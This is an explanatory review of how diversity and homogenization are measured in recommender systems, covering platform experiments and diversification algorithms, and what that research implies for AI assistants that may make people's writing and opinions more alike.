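# What research on recommender diversity implies for AI assistants that make reading, writing and opinions more alike

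## What homogenization means and how diversity is counted

Homogenization is the process by which people's reading, writing or opinions become more alike than they would have been without a particular system. Similarity alone is not enough, since a whole country may read about the same election because the election took place, without any software playing a part. Recommenders and AI assistants are both now accused of homogenizing people. A recommender picks and orders existing items, such as videos, articles or songs, for a user. *Exposure diversity as a design principle* (2016) describes recommenders as filtering systems that use patterns of behaviour to predict what someone will prefer from a collection. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers questions and drafts or rewrites text for a user.

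Critics have raised two conflicting concerns about recommenders. The American activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in 2011 for personalization that limits people's contact with material outside their existing preferences. Other writers feared that recommenders would steer everybody to the same few hits, which would be hard to do if people were in separate bubbles. With AI assistants, the worry is mostly sameness. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses "homogenization" for reduced diversity across users' outputs, which can happen even as each person's essay improves. Whether two decades of work on recommenders can inform that worry depends first on whether the two literatures measure the same thing.

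### From supply to belief

Variety can shrink at several points between when an item is made and when someone forms an opinion. Producers create a supply of items, a system shows a person some of them (exposure), and the person reads, plays or uses a few of those (consumption). What people consume may then affect what they write and believe. Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj (2023), in *Platforms and Exposure Diversity*, use a coarser division from media policy: source diversity (who produces), content diversity (the views, origins and languages in the material) and exposure diversity (both what audiences encounter and what they engage with). Combining exposure and consumption hides cases where a news app shows a reader articles from twenty outlets but the reader opens articles from only one.

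The supply of content can change in response to the recommender. In the simulations of *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for studying the social effects of recommenders, creators adjusted their output to feedback from users, and each creator's range narrowed over time, even when the recommendations were random. Similarity between two users is commonly measured with the Jaccard index, the number of items both consumed divided by the number either consumed. This measure is reasonable when the supply is fixed, but *T-RECS* warns that it misses part of what happens once creators adapt. If creators drift towards the same material, two people can read entirely different articles with much the same content and still have a Jaccard index of zero.

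An assistant creates its answer only when someone asks, so supply and exposure happen together, and a user who asks for a draft may send it after barely reading it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a loop in which models favour common patterns, users adopt those patterns, and the patterns become more common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different leading models often give highly similar answers to open-ended questions, but it says only that this convergence "may" spread into what people write.

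One experiment suggests that how varied people's writing is depends on what they use the assistant for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who received AI-generated ideas produced the most uniform pool of metaphors of the three conditions. When people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording, the metaphors stayed varied.

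### Three quantities under one name

In this literature, "diversity" refers to three quantities. Within-person diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Between-person difference is how much people's consumption, writing or opinions differ from one another's. Aggregate concentration is how much of a population's total consumption goes to a few items or sources. Homogenization is a fall in between-person difference, and neither of the other two quantities measures it.

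Researchers use the term "aggregate diversity" for different things, which makes the confusion easy. In *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, its simplest form is the number of distinct items that a system recommends to any user. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), which reports a podcast experiment on Spotify, uses the term for how much listeners' habits differ from one another. A reader who compares the two papers by their summaries could see a contradiction where none exists, or miss a real one.

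*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) measures individual diversity, collective diversity, concentration and similarity between users together, and notes that researchers often use these measures in isolation, with fragmented results. How diverse a person's consumption appears also depends heavily on the formula. The paper measures individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, calculated over the items that a person has consumed at least once. Someone who plays one song a thousand times therefore gets the same score, 0, as someone who plays a thousand songs once each.

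### Entropy, concentration and four readers

Most measurements of diversity use one of two formulas, Shannon entropy or the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of consumption that goes to each item and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all consumption goes to one item and highest when all the shares are equal. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses the same formula, with logarithms to base 2, to measure how widely a society of AI agents spreads over different behaviours. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p², and it rises with concentration. Competition authorities usually enter the shares as percentages, so a market with a single firm scores 10,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The same market scores 1 in a less common version, explained by ProMarket (2024),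 that uses shares between 0 and 1.

Holtz and colleagues use a platform with four users and four articles, A, B, C and D, to show how a recommender could broaden each person's consumption while concentrating the total. At first, each user reads a different article. Then all four switch to reading A and B. The following table adds figures for this change and two further cases.

| What the four users read | Average within-person entropy | Aggregate entropy | Aggregate HHI | Between-person difference |
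|---|---|---|---|---|
| One different article each | 0 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| All read A and B equally | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All read A, B, C and D equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two read A and B, two read C and D | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

An analyst who saw only the platform's totals could not tell four specialists with no reading in common from four people with the same reading list. Aggregate entropy is 1.39 and the HHI is 0.25 in both cases.

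The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and an exact identity ties it to the two entropy columns. If every user counts equally,

aggregate entropy = average within-person entropy + Jensen–Shannon divergence between users.

*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the general form of the divergence, for any weights. For each user, every article's share of their reading is multiplied by the logarithm of that share divided by the article's pooled share. The results are added up for each user, then averaged over users. Each specialist puts a share of 1 on an article whose pooled share is a quarter, so the divergence is ln(1 ÷ ¼), or about 1.39. When everyone reads the same mix, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows that this quantity is also the mutual information between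 reader and item, which measures how much knowing who someone is helps in guessing what they are reading. Knowing this identifies a specialist's article exactly, but doesn't help when everyone reads the same mix.

Ecologists make the same split. In a district's ponds, for example, alpha diversity is the average variety within a pond, beta diversity is the variation between ponds, and gamma diversity is the variety of the whole district. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) recommends using the exponential of entropy, which is easier to picture. An entropy of 0.69 becomes 2 equally read articles, and 1.39 becomes 4. Taking the exponential also turns the sum in the identity into a product. For four specialists, the product is 1 article per person times 4 distinct readerships, while for four identical readers of everything it is 4 articles per person times 1 readership.

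Giving everyone the same balanced selection therefore widens each person's reading while making people more alike. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) similarly notes that a system that recommends one highly varied set to everyone achieves high individual diversity without high aggregate diversity. The table also shows that when the shared set covers the whole catalogue, aggregate diversity is at its maximum too, and only a comparison between users reveals that they all received the same items.

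Aggregate entropy also has a maximum, which is 1.39 for four articles. If a population's total reading is already evenly spread across the articles, aggregate entropy cannot rise, so any gain in within-person diversity reduces between-person difference by the same amount. If total reading is concentrated on a few items, both can grow.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulated 1,000 users who each chose one item a round for 100 rounds. One recommender promoted to everyone the items that were popular for their genre. Compared with no recommendations, each user chose from a wider range of genres, but the users' average genres became more alike. A second recommender favoured niche items. Users with mainstream tastes then explored in both directions while niche users stayed near their own preferences, so diversity rose both within users' choices and between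 users. The simulated users followed a fixed rule, so the results cannot settle what people would do, but they show that one kind of diversity can rise while the other falls. The paper's "homogeneity" score combines the two and falls when either rises, so a population that moved to the same broad range of genres could score as less homogeneous.

The arithmetic is exact, but the data that go into it may mislead. If four people with identical tastes each picked one of the four articles at random, they would all pick the same one only once in 64 tries on average, and the rest of the time they would look different from one another. Short observation periods therefore exaggerate the differences between people. The identity also holds only if both figures weight people the same way. If the aggregate figure comes from total plays, heavy users count for more in it, so the within-person average must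 give them the same extra weight.

Entropy and the HHI also treat all items as equally different from one another. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) separates variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly they share the total) and disparity (how different the types are). The two formulas capture only variety and balance. Stirling argues that twenty kinds of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, though a count of species ranks the beetles higher. Similarly, four reports of the same speech have an entropy of 1.39, the same as one article each on the speech, malaria, chess and tax law.

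The choice of categories therefore determines part of the result before anyone collects data. In the Spotify experiment, a podcast with four category tags counted as a quarter of a play in each, so playing one episode gave a listener the same entropy as playing four shows from four separate categories. The problem is worse for text. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) observes that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one meaning, and concludes that diversity is meaningful only relative to a specified context.

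### When variety is worth having

Different reasons for wanting variety call for different measures of diversity. Individuals want to discover things, which depends on within-person diversity. Producers want a fair chance of reaching an audience, which depends on aggregate concentration. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* makes this link between aggregate diversity and fairness of exposure.

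A society's stock of ideas depends on people thinking of different things. Sourati and colleagues base their case on research that credits varied perspectives with helping groups solve problems and adapt. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) adds that users have trouble noticing a loss of variety, because each feels more creative with the assistant while the range of ideas across the whole population narrows. Giving everyone the same balanced reading list would help with discovery and, if the list were long enough, with fairness to producers. It could still shrink the stock of ideas, to the extent that people draw on what they read when they think and write.

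For some questions, variety in the answers is an error. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests to assistants into eight types according to which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A mathematics problem should keep its solution but may allow several methods, and a riddle or a request for gift ideas allows answers to differ in almost every way. Cases in between are harder, because an assistant that varied its account of history for the sake of variety could misrepresent events.

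Matters of taste can also have something like a right answer. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models part of an item's value as common to everyone. As that part grows, some overlap in what people consume becomes optimal, because even users who knew exactly what they would enjoy would choose many of the same things. Making their choices more different would mean giving some of them worse items. Stirling notes more generally that deliberate diversification promotes options that would otherwise rank lower, so it usually has drawbacks.

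News is harder to judge, since overlap in what people read has a civic use. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes a Fragmentation score that runs from 0, when all users see the same news stories, to 1, when they see none in common. It treats a low score as a sign of a joint public agenda. The score counts articles about the same event as one story even when their perspectives differ, so two readers can see quite different reporting and still count as sharing an agenda.

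## Whether recommenders make people's consumption more alike

Randomized experiments on live platforms have found that recommenders can make people's consumption either more alike or less alike. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some experiments compared a recommender with no recommendations, some with one list for everybody, and others with an older recommender. None of the experiments below set out to make consumption more varied, so they show what ordinary recommenders do without deliberate diversification.

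### Popularity bias and the feedback loop

Most recommenders learn from records of what people have clicked, bought or played. Popular items have more of these records, so the system can predict more reliably who will like them. That makes them safer suggestions than obscure items with few records, so the system shows them more often, a tendency researchers call popularity bias. Some of the people who see a popular item choose it, which adds to the records the system learns from next. An obscure film that a thousand people would love may never get enough viewings for the system to find those people.

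Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, gave an early mathematical model of the loop in a market with two products, white and black. Customers arrive one at a time, and without recommendations each would buy white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far. A customer accepts the suggestion with probability r and otherwise buys what they would have bought without it. The next customer therefore buys white with probability p(1 − r) + r when white is ahead, and p(1 − r) when it is behind. In the long run, white's market share settles at one of these two values.

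Suppose that 70% of customers would choose white unaided (p = 0.7) and that half of all customers accept the suggestion (r = 0.5). White's share then settles at 85% in about 73% of simulations and at 35% in the rest, so a few chance early sales can make the product that most people like less the permanent best-seller. With a stronger initial preference and a weaker recommender, luck matters less but concentration still grows. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.25, white always ends up with about 93%. The loop can also even out a market. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.25, white ends up with either 70% or 45%, and 45% is closer to an even split than the original 60%. For most values of p and r, however, the average effect is more concentration.

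Every customer in this model has the same p, so it cannot show whether people with different tastes converge. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also simulated consumers with varied tastes who used working versions of collaborative filtering. This common method recommends what similar customers bought. They found that a recommender can lead each person to new products while leading similar people to the same ones, so individual diversity rises as aggregate diversity falls. Giving popular items less weight, as some companies do, was not always enough to prevent this. But they noted that a recommender can increase diversity if it replaces a best-seller list, which favours popular items even more.

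In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learned from people who were already receiving recommendations. They found that this feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off.

### Compared with no recommendations

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) tested the loop's predictions on real shoppers. A large North American retailer ran the experiment on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About 876,000 users saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel on each product page that listed either what the product's viewers also viewed or what its buyers also bought.

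Sales became more concentrated with both panels, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. With the purchase-based panel, the coefficient rose in 15 of the retailer's 16 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. In the home and pets department, it rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The best-selling subcategory in the catalogue accounted for 2.2% of purchases without recommendations and 5.6% with the purchase-based panel.

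Individual diversity showed no consistent change. This is weak evidence that it stayed the same, since most buyers bought only one item during the experiment and variety can't be measured from a single purchase. In the more informative data on films, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell. Customers who saw the purchase-based panel bought across more genres, but the leading genre's share of sales was 11 percentage points higher than in the group without recommendations. Across the catalogue, people also explored more but converged on the same subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar linked two subcategories whenever someone had bought from both, and the five best-selling subcategories went from an average of 36 links to 52.

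The experiment did not directly measure how much people differed from one another. If individual diversity did hold steady, the entropy identity would imply that people became more alike. That identity does not apply exactly to the Gini coefficient, but the links between subcategories also suggest that people became more alike.

Purchases per buyer rose by about 5% with the purchase-based panel. The less popular half of the subcategories lost market share but still sold more than they did without recommendations. A small producer could therefore gain from the same system that made customers' baskets more alike.

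### Compared with one list for many people

The Spotify experiment that Holtz and colleagues analysed instead compared two ways of choosing which podcasts to suggest. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten suggested podcasts to 852,937 premium users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. In the control group, the shelf held the ten podcasts most popular with people of the user's gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose ten for each user, based mainly on the music they had listened to.

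Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. All of the increase came from more people trying podcasts, with the share of users who streamed at least one rising from 4.8% to 6.5%. Among those who did, the entropy of each person's podcast categories was 11.5% lower than in the control group.

The paper calls its measure of between-person difference "intragroup diversity". It describes each listener by the share of their streams that went to each of Spotify's 13 podcast categories, and compares those shares with the average listener's using cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two sets of shares match and 0 when they have no category in common. The score is

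intragroup diversity = average over listeners of (1 − cosine similarity)².

Personalization raised the score by 6.0%, from 0.710 to 0.753. With 13 categories, however, the formula as printed cannot produce a score above about 0.72 (1 − 1/√13). The actual calculation must have differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is more believable because total listening also spread out. The Gini coefficient of streams across the 1,000 most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. When each person's listening narrows and the total spreads out, people are probably listening to different things.

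The evidence that each person's listening narrowed also has problems. The 11.5% figure compares only people who streamed something, and personalization had brought in many of those in the treatment group, so randomization no longer ensured that the two groups of listeners were comparable. Including everyone doesn't solve this, because non-listeners have an entropy of zero and the average then rises by 21% simply because more people listened. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found that their entropy fell by 11.3%. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those personalization brought in.

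People also listened very little. Streamers in the control group averaged about 1.6 streams each, and the shelf disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. With so few streams, a person's entropy depends heavily on how many category tags one or two podcasts have. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from personalized picks having fewer tags.

The effects shrank quickly after the test, and some vanished. Two weeks of personalized suggestions evidently did not create lasting habits. But the follow-up is hard to interpret because Spotify briefly removed the shelf and then, in late May, gave the personalized version to all users, so the two groups were treated the same for much of that period.

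*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a longer experiment, which followed repeat visitors to a major German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. Normally, an editor ordered the homepage articles, and everyone who visited at a given moment saw the same order. During the experiment, the fourth article on each visit was randomly either the editor's choice or one that an algorithm had picked for that reader from the roughly 80 on the page.

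Individual readers' clicks on the fourth article were more concentrated by topic when the algorithm chose it. The HHI (a measure of concentration) of their clicks across news categories was 6% higher on average, and the gap grew with more visits. The increase was largest for readers whose clicks were already concentrated before the experiment.

The algorithm needed personal data to do well. Across all visits, its choices got 1.1% fewer clicks on average than the editor's. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits with that reader's other visits, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more. The editor did better with people who had visited up to about three times, but the algorithm's choices got 18.5% more clicks from those with 50 visits. Narrowing and accuracy therefore increased together. When a coding error cut the algorithm off from new personal data for six days, clicks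 on its choices fell to 11% below those on the editor's.

The experiment changed only the article in the fourth position on the page, which received about 3% of the site's clicks. Giving readers different articles there made what they were shown less alike than a single order for everyone would have, but the researchers did not measure whether their overall reading also became less alike.

### Compared with an older recommender

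Large platforms have had personalized recommendations for years, so the practical question for them is how further improvements affect consumption. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, examined this in an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received each update Netflix released. The updates were routine, such as retraining the ranking models and giving different weights to plays and thumbs-up ratings, and none targeted titles by popularity.

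The updates reduced the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% but the HHI of plays by only 1.2%, plausibly because people can also search for a famous title or continue a series they have started. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, nearly all of it to titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity, and the bottom half barely gained. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model of three titles: a superstar, a moderately popular one and a niche one. A viewer's enjoyment of a title is its general appeal plus that viewer's personal taste for it. The recommender suggests one title, either the viewer's favourite or, if it fails to identify that, the superstar. Better technology makes it more likely to identify the favourite.

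To see why the middle title gains most, suppose that out of 100 viewers, 50 like the superstar best, 40 the middle title and 10 the niche one. A recommender that identifies half of the middle title's fans and a tenth of the niche title's fans will suggest the middle title to 20 people, the niche title to 1 and the superstar to the other 79. If an update lets it identify 60% and 20% of those fans, it will suggest the middle title to 24 people, the niche title to 2 and the superstar to 74. The middle title gains four recommendations and the niche title only one, even though the share of niche fans identified has doubled, because the niche title has so few fans. Total viewing also rises, because some of the newly identified fans would have watched nothing if the system had suggested the superstar.

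Aridor and colleagues assume, however, that improvements help the middle title's fans most in total. They argue that this holds for a mature system with plenty of data on middle titles and very little on niche ones, but they do not expect it to hold at every stage. The experiment's results for shares and viewing fit the model's predictions, but the experiment cannot show that this mechanism produced them.

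The new choices were not clearly better than the old ones. Subscribers found 1.3% more titles they watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter), but the share of plays that reached this mark fell slightly, as did the share of ratings that were positive. The researchers suggest that the updates led people to try extra titles they cared about less. All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project, and the result reflects well on the company's product, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

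### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments measured different parts of the question, and only the Spotify one put a number on between-person difference.

| Experiment | Compared with | Within-person diversity | Aggregate concentration | Between-person difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer (Lee and Hosanagar) | No recommendations | No consistent change; up for films | Up | No direct measure; probably down |
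| Spotify (Holtz and colleagues) | Popularity list for each demographic group | Down among streamers | Down | Up |
| German news site (Claussen and colleagues) | Editor's order, the same for everyone | Down for one position on the page | No measure | No measure |
| Netflix (Aridor and colleagues) | The recommender as it was before the test | No entropy or HHI; distinct titles up 1.2% | Down | No measure |

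Most results in the table can be explained if a shared popularity list makes people's consumption more alike, while accurate personalization narrows each person's consumption and makes people differ more from one another. The Spotify results fit both parts of this explanation, and the German results fit the narrowing. The Netflix results fit less well, because the number of distinct titles each subscriber played rose about twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the total number of plays. That is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing. Plays may have become less concentrated because people differed more, because each person watched a wider range, or both.

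The retailer's experiment looks like a counterexample, since a recommender that used customers' histories concentrated sales. Holtz and colleagues suggested that their own results might differ partly because they had counted categories, while earlier researchers had counted sales. Their appendix makes this explanation less likely, because personalization still reduced concentration when they calculated the Gini coefficient of streams, much as the retail researchers had done with sales.

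The retailer's panels were also only partly personalized. First-time visitors to a product page all saw the same recommendations, and the panel adapted only as someone viewed more items. About half of the users were new to the site, and most visited only once during the experiment. For many of them, the panel was effectively a shared list attached to each product, while the control group had no list. On this reading, the explanation predicts the rise in concentration. Lee and Hosanagar had considered using a list of best-sellers as the comparison, but rejected it because no retailer they knew of put one on its product pages. Compared with such a list, the same panels might have appeared to increase diversity, as the 2009 simulations implied.

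This interpretation came after the results, so it still needs a separate test. An experimenter could randomly give users of one platform no recommendations, a shared popularity list or a personalized list, and measure all three kinds of diversity in each group, which none of the four experiments did.

*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) used observational data on recommendations based on the features of products rather than on other customers' behaviour. According to Lee and Hosanagar's summary, aggregate sales became more diverse, but people's consumption also overlapped more. Part of the overlap may be because people who buy more things are more likely to have some in common. Even so, the finding suggests that Netflix's fall in concentration doesn't prove that its subscribers' viewing grew apart.

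## How diversification algorithms work

Diversification means changing a recommender to make its output more varied. Large recommenders narrow their catalogues in stages, so engineers often apply diversification near the end. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, describe these stages for a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. A fast matching stage retrieves thousands of candidates from millions of videos. Ranking models then score the candidates by how likely the user is to respond well, and cut them to a few tens. A re-ranking stage arranges the remaining videos into the list the user sees.

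Ranking models usually score each item separately, so the highest-scoring items can be very similar. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) describe an Amazon customer who has bought many of Hermann Hesse's books and whose top five recommendations are all by Hesse. Each is a good prediction, but the fifth adds little to the other four. A re-ranker can avoid this because it evaluates the list as a whole.

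A re-ranker can only choose from the candidates it receives. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on one family of re-rankers and found that most used the top 100 candidates, though some used as few as 10 or as many as 1,000. A short candidate list prevents the re-ranker from promoting very poor matches. But if all 100 candidates are football reports, no re-ranking will produce a varied list. Some researchers therefore diversify the candidate list itself, as *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) does for news.

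### Interleaving and redundancy removal

Interleaving groups the candidates by topic and takes the most relevant remaining item from each topic in turn. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) used it on the Dutch news site NU.nl in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*. In their example, the ranking starts with ten sports articles, followed by three on politics, two more on sports and one on the economy. Interleaving turns this into a list of six: sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports. This moves the economy article from 16th place to third.

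The method depends on good topic labels. NU.nl had only six topics, so a list that covered as many as possible often included topics the reader didn't care about. The second article from a topic was often very similar to the first, and articles about one celebrity could appear under three different topics. The site also had 25 subtopics, but using those would have let a topic with many subtopics fill the list, which the editors would not accept.

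Verachtert and colleagues therefore also tried removing redundant articles, using embeddings instead of labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. For a list of five, the algorithm starts with the ten most relevant articles and calculates the similarity between every pair. It adds up each article's similarity to the others, removes the article with the highest total, and repeats this until five remain. This reduces intra-list similarity, the average similarity between pairs of items in a list.

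The method adapts one by Ziegler and colleagues, which adds items instead of removing them. Their method starts with the most relevant book, then ranks the remaining candidates twice, by relevance and by dissimilarity to the books already on the list. It next adds the book with the best weighted average of the two ranks. Because it uses ranks, it treats a book that is slightly less relevant than the one ranked above it the same as one that is much less relevant.

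A bigger problem with removal is that it ignores relevance once it has its starting set. Suppose a site needs two articles and has three candidates. A1 and A2 report the same match, with relevance 0.9 and 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other. B is about something else and has relevance 0.7. Its similarity is 0.1 to A1 and 0.05 to A2. Each article's total similarity to the other two is 1.0 for A1, 0.95 for A2 and 0.15 for B, so the algorithm removes A1, the most relevant of the three. It would still remove A1 if A2's relevance were only 0.3.

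### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method that weighs relevance against similarity at every step. They designed maximal marginal relevance for search results and summaries, but recommenders now use it widely. It starts with the most relevant item, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

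λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen.

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula ranks by relevance alone, and at 0 it considers only similarity. With A1 in first place, the choice for second place depends on λ:

| Candidate | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.675 |
| B | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.62 |
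| Choice | B | A2 |

The choice switches from B to A2 when λ rises above about 0.84, but that threshold applies only to this scale of relevance scores. If the site scored relevance out of five, the three articles would have 4.5, 4.25 and 3.5. A2 would then beat B by 2.705 to 2.42 at a λ of 0.7, even though the articles and the reader were the same.

Carbonell and Goldstein wanted people to adjust λ themselves. They suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on the most important parts.

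### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance compares a candidate only with the most similar item on the list. Suppose a list has two unrelated articles and the next candidate only repeats what they say. If its embedding lies halfway between theirs, its similarity to each is about 0.71, so the formula treats it as partly new.

A determinantal point process avoids this mistake by evaluating whole sets of items. According to *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), physicists first used these processes to model particles called fermions. In a recommender, each item is an arrow whose direction comes from its embedding and whose length is its predicted relevance. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, which has a large area if they are long and point in different directions. With more items, the area becomes a volume. The article that combines two others adds no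 volume because its arrow lies in the same plane as theirs.

The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the square of this volume. *MO-PaDGAN* (2020), a paper on generating engineering designs, writes it as a product that separates quality from diversity:

probability of a set ∝ (product of the squared qualities) × (determinant of the similarity matrix).

For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². A1 and A2 together score 0.9² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.11, while A1 and B score 0.9² × 0.7² × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.39. The process therefore favours pairing A1 with B.

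It does not always choose them, because a true determinantal point process draws sets at random. If it had to pick two of the three articles, it would choose A1 and B 46% of the time, A2 and B 41%, and the two match reports 13%. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, use this kind of sampling in pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on books, films and performances. Each time someone refreshes the page, the app draws a new set of 60 items from 1,000 candidates. YouTube's version, by their account, instead adds whichever item increases the determinant most, so it always gives a particular new user the same first set.

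Volume can easily outweigh quality. In an offline test, Ibrahim and colleagues used the average similarity between users and their recommendations as a proxy for relevance. The average was 0.525 without the process and 0.399 with it. When they gave every item the same quality, so that only volume mattered, it was 0.381. The quality scores therefore recovered very little of the lost relevance, and the researchers plan to give them more weight.

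Exact sampling can also be slow, so pass Culture shortens its embeddings from 384 numbers to 64. This limits each list to 64 items, because more than 64 arrows in 64 dimensions have no volume. The app's lists of 60 are already close to that limit. The app then sorts the chosen items by popularity, so familiar ones can still appear at the top of the page.

### Calibration

Someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films might reasonably expect about three action films in a list of ten. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) shows why a recommender that aims only for accuracy may offer none. If it knows only the person's genre mix, guessing "romance" every time is right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion is right only 58% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). Knowing more about each film doesn't necessarily help. In a large set of film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre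 was only about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This person is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance is more likely to be played than the top action film.

Calibration corrects this by matching the list's genre mix to the user's history. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

mismatch = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. A small adjustment to q prevents division by zero. The re-ranker builds the list one film at a time, each time choosing the film that gives the highest value of (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × mismatch. Here a higher λ means more calibration, the reverse of its role in maximal marginal relevance.

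With Steck's adjustment, ten romances have a mismatch of 1.13. Swapping one for an action film reduces it to 0.15, and a list of seven romances and three action films reduces it to 0. The formula therefore penalizes leaving out a genre much more than getting the proportions moderately wrong. A method that only maximized variety between the two genres would choose an even split, which has a mismatch of 0.08.

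Calibration can also make a list less varied. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that this may happen to someone whose history covers a single interest, and that old viewing may no longer reflect what a person wants. The history also depends partly on what the recommender showed. Steck acknowledged that calibration does not get users out of a filter bubble, and suggested blending the user's genre mix with one that includes every genre, such as the average across all users.

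In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) chose Associated Press articles for a daily newsletter using one target specific to each reader and another shared by all readers. Their algorithm matches the topics to each reader's past clicks, and the balance of domestic and world news to what the agency published that day. Someone who has only read about American sport may therefore receive sports news from abroad.

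### Exploration

All the methods so far rely on the system's existing estimates of what someone likes. With exploration, the system shows items whose appeal is uncertain to improve those estimates. Li and colleagues examined a month of records from about 66,000 users and found that most saw largely the same categories of video all month as in the first week. The system therefore had little chance to discover their other interests.

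The matching stage used Thompson sampling, a standard method for deciding when to try uncertain options. For each category, the system counts positive responses, such as comments, and negative ones, such as leaving within three seconds. It then draws a random number from a probability distribution based on those counts, and the categories with the highest numbers supply extra candidates.

Suppose one category has 60 positive and 40 negative responses, while a new category has one of each. If the system adds one to every count as a starting assumption, it draws the higher number for the new category about 36% of the time, because two responses reveal little about that category. If the new category later reaches 40 positive and 60 negative responses, its number is higher less than 1% of the time, so the system explores less as evidence accumulates.

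Later stages can undo this work, because a ranking model trained on past behaviour will give unfamiliar videos low scores. The platform therefore guarantees some of them a high rank in the first round of scoring. It chooses these from a pool of widely praised videos, which reduces the risk of a bad first impression but could lead to many users being shown the same few.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler rule in a later ranking stage. The system occasionally lowers the scores of one category the user watches heavily, or raises the scores of one that is outside their recent favourites but that a model predicts they might watch next. It uses a prediction because promoting unfamiliar categories at random would often produce videos the user dislikes.

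### Coverage and difference between people

Each of these methods builds one user's list without taking into account what other users receive. The methods change what people are shown, and any effect on what they consume depends on what they then choose.

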